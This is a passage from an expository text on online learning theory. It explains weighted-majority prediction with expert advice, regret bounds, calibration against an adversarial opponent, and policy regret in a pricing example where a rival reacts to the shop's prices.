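An agent can also do without probabilities about its environment and aim to predict nearly as well as the best of several advisers. Suppose ten advisers predict yes or no in each of 10,000 rounds. The agent need not know how the advisers work or how the outcomes arise.

In a randomized version of the *weighted-majority* method, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, every adviser starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the agent picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. It then multiplies the weight of every adviser that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. With η = 0.043, each mistake reduces an adviser's weight by about 4 per cent.

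To see why this works, let N be the number of advisers, T the number of rounds, L the agent's expected number of mistakes, and L* the number made by the best adviser. The total weight starts at N and can't end below e^(−ηL*), which is the best adviser's final weight. If the agent has a probability p of being wrong in some round, then advisers with a share p of the weight are wrong, and the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least ηp − η²/8. Adding up all the rounds and rearranging gives

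L ≤ L* + (log N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the last two terms equal, and their sum is then √((T/2) log N). With ten advisers and 10,000 rounds, the sum is about 107, so if the best adviser is wrong 2,000 times, the agent can expect at most about 2,107 mistakes. With a million advisers, the sum rises only to about 263.

The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including the doubling coin. An adviser who predicts that each toss will repeat the last makes at most ten mistakes in the first 1,023 tosses of that coin. An agent with that adviser and nine others can expect to make at most about 44 mistakes, whereas someone who bets with Laplace's rule makes more than 300. But the bound depends on how well the best adviser does, so if all ten do badly, the agent may do badly too.

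The agent must randomize because an opponent that can predict a deterministic agent can make it wrong in all 10,000 rounds. If two of the advisers are "always yes" and "always no", one of them will be wrong at most 5,000 times, so the agent's regret is at least 5,000. Randomizing works even against an opponent that knows the method and all the weights, as long as it can't foresee the random draw. Ingrid likewise needed a coin that Omega couldn't predict in order to bet safely against it.

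An agent usually sees only the result of the action it took, not what the other actions would have earned. It can estimate the missing results by dividing each reward by the probability with which it chose that action, as in the switchback experiments. These estimates are noisy, and the regret bound for ten actions and 10,000 rounds is about 680, compared with 107 when the agent sees every action's result.

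### Calibration against an opponent

A forecaster who states probabilities faces a similar opponent. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, for each probability stated, the event happens about that often. For example, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain.

In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who knows the method can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. Both on the rainy days and on the dry days, the forecasts are then wrong by at least 50 percentage points on average. This applies to every Bayesian with a fixed prior, however broad, because such a forecaster is deterministic. If a program can compute the Bayesian's forecasts, a slightly longer program can produce the sequence on which they fail.

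Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on any sequence, to any desired accuracy, if the opponent can't foresee the random draw. Foster later published a simpler version of the method, in which the forecaster gives the chance of rain only as 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on. The forecaster looks for two neighbouring values where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower and less often after the higher. Such a pair exists unless some value has been exactly right so far, because it can't have rained less often than a forecast of 0 or more often than a forecast of 100 per cent.

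Suppose it has rained on 12 more of the 40 per cent days than forecast, and on 4 fewer of the 50 per cent days. The forecaster then says 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4. These probabilities balance the two errors, since 1/4 × 12 = 3/4 × 4. Rain would tend to increase the first error and reduce the second, and a dry day would do the opposite. The expected effects almost cancel, so the opponent can't make the errors build up beyond about the 10-point gap between forecasts. A finer grid of forecasts makes the remaining error smaller.

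A forecaster can be calibrated without understanding the weather, so calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could forecast much more accurately.

### When the environment reacts

Another limit of the guarantee for advice matters more to agents than to forecasters. The guarantee compares the agent's score with the scores its advisers would have got on the same history, but the history might have been different if the agent had followed different advice.

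Suppose a shop can charge a high or a low price each day, and its only rival copies whatever the shop charged the day before. The shop earns 3 on a day when both charge the high price and 1 when both charge the low price. It earns 4 if only it charges the low price, and nothing if only the rival does. The rival charges the high price on the first day.

If the shop always charges the low price, it earns 4 on the first day and 1 a day after that, or 10,003 over 10,000 days. Its regret is zero, because an adviser who always recommended the high price would have earned only 3 in total against the same record of rival prices. But if the shop had followed that adviser, the rival would have kept its price high too, and the shop would have earned 30,000. An agent that only minimizes ordinary regret will learn to charge the low price, because the low price earns 1 more than the high price on any given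 day.

Policy regret counts the rival's reactions, so it includes the missing 19,997. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proved in 2012 that if the environment can react to arbitrarily old actions, no method can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than time. The two doors show why, since every policy has an expected loss of at least 1/2 per day in one of the two environments. The agent's ordinary regret, however, is at most 1, because after the first day no advice would have changed its reward.

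If the environment reacts only to a limited number of recent actions, an agent can do much better by repeating each action for a block of days longer than that limit. The shop would then find that it earns about 3 a day in blocks with the high price and about 1 in blocks with the low price. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that with suitable blocks, policy regret grows only in proportion to T^(2/3), which for 10,000 days is about 464, ignoring constants. As in the coffee experiments, the agent must know the limit beforehand.
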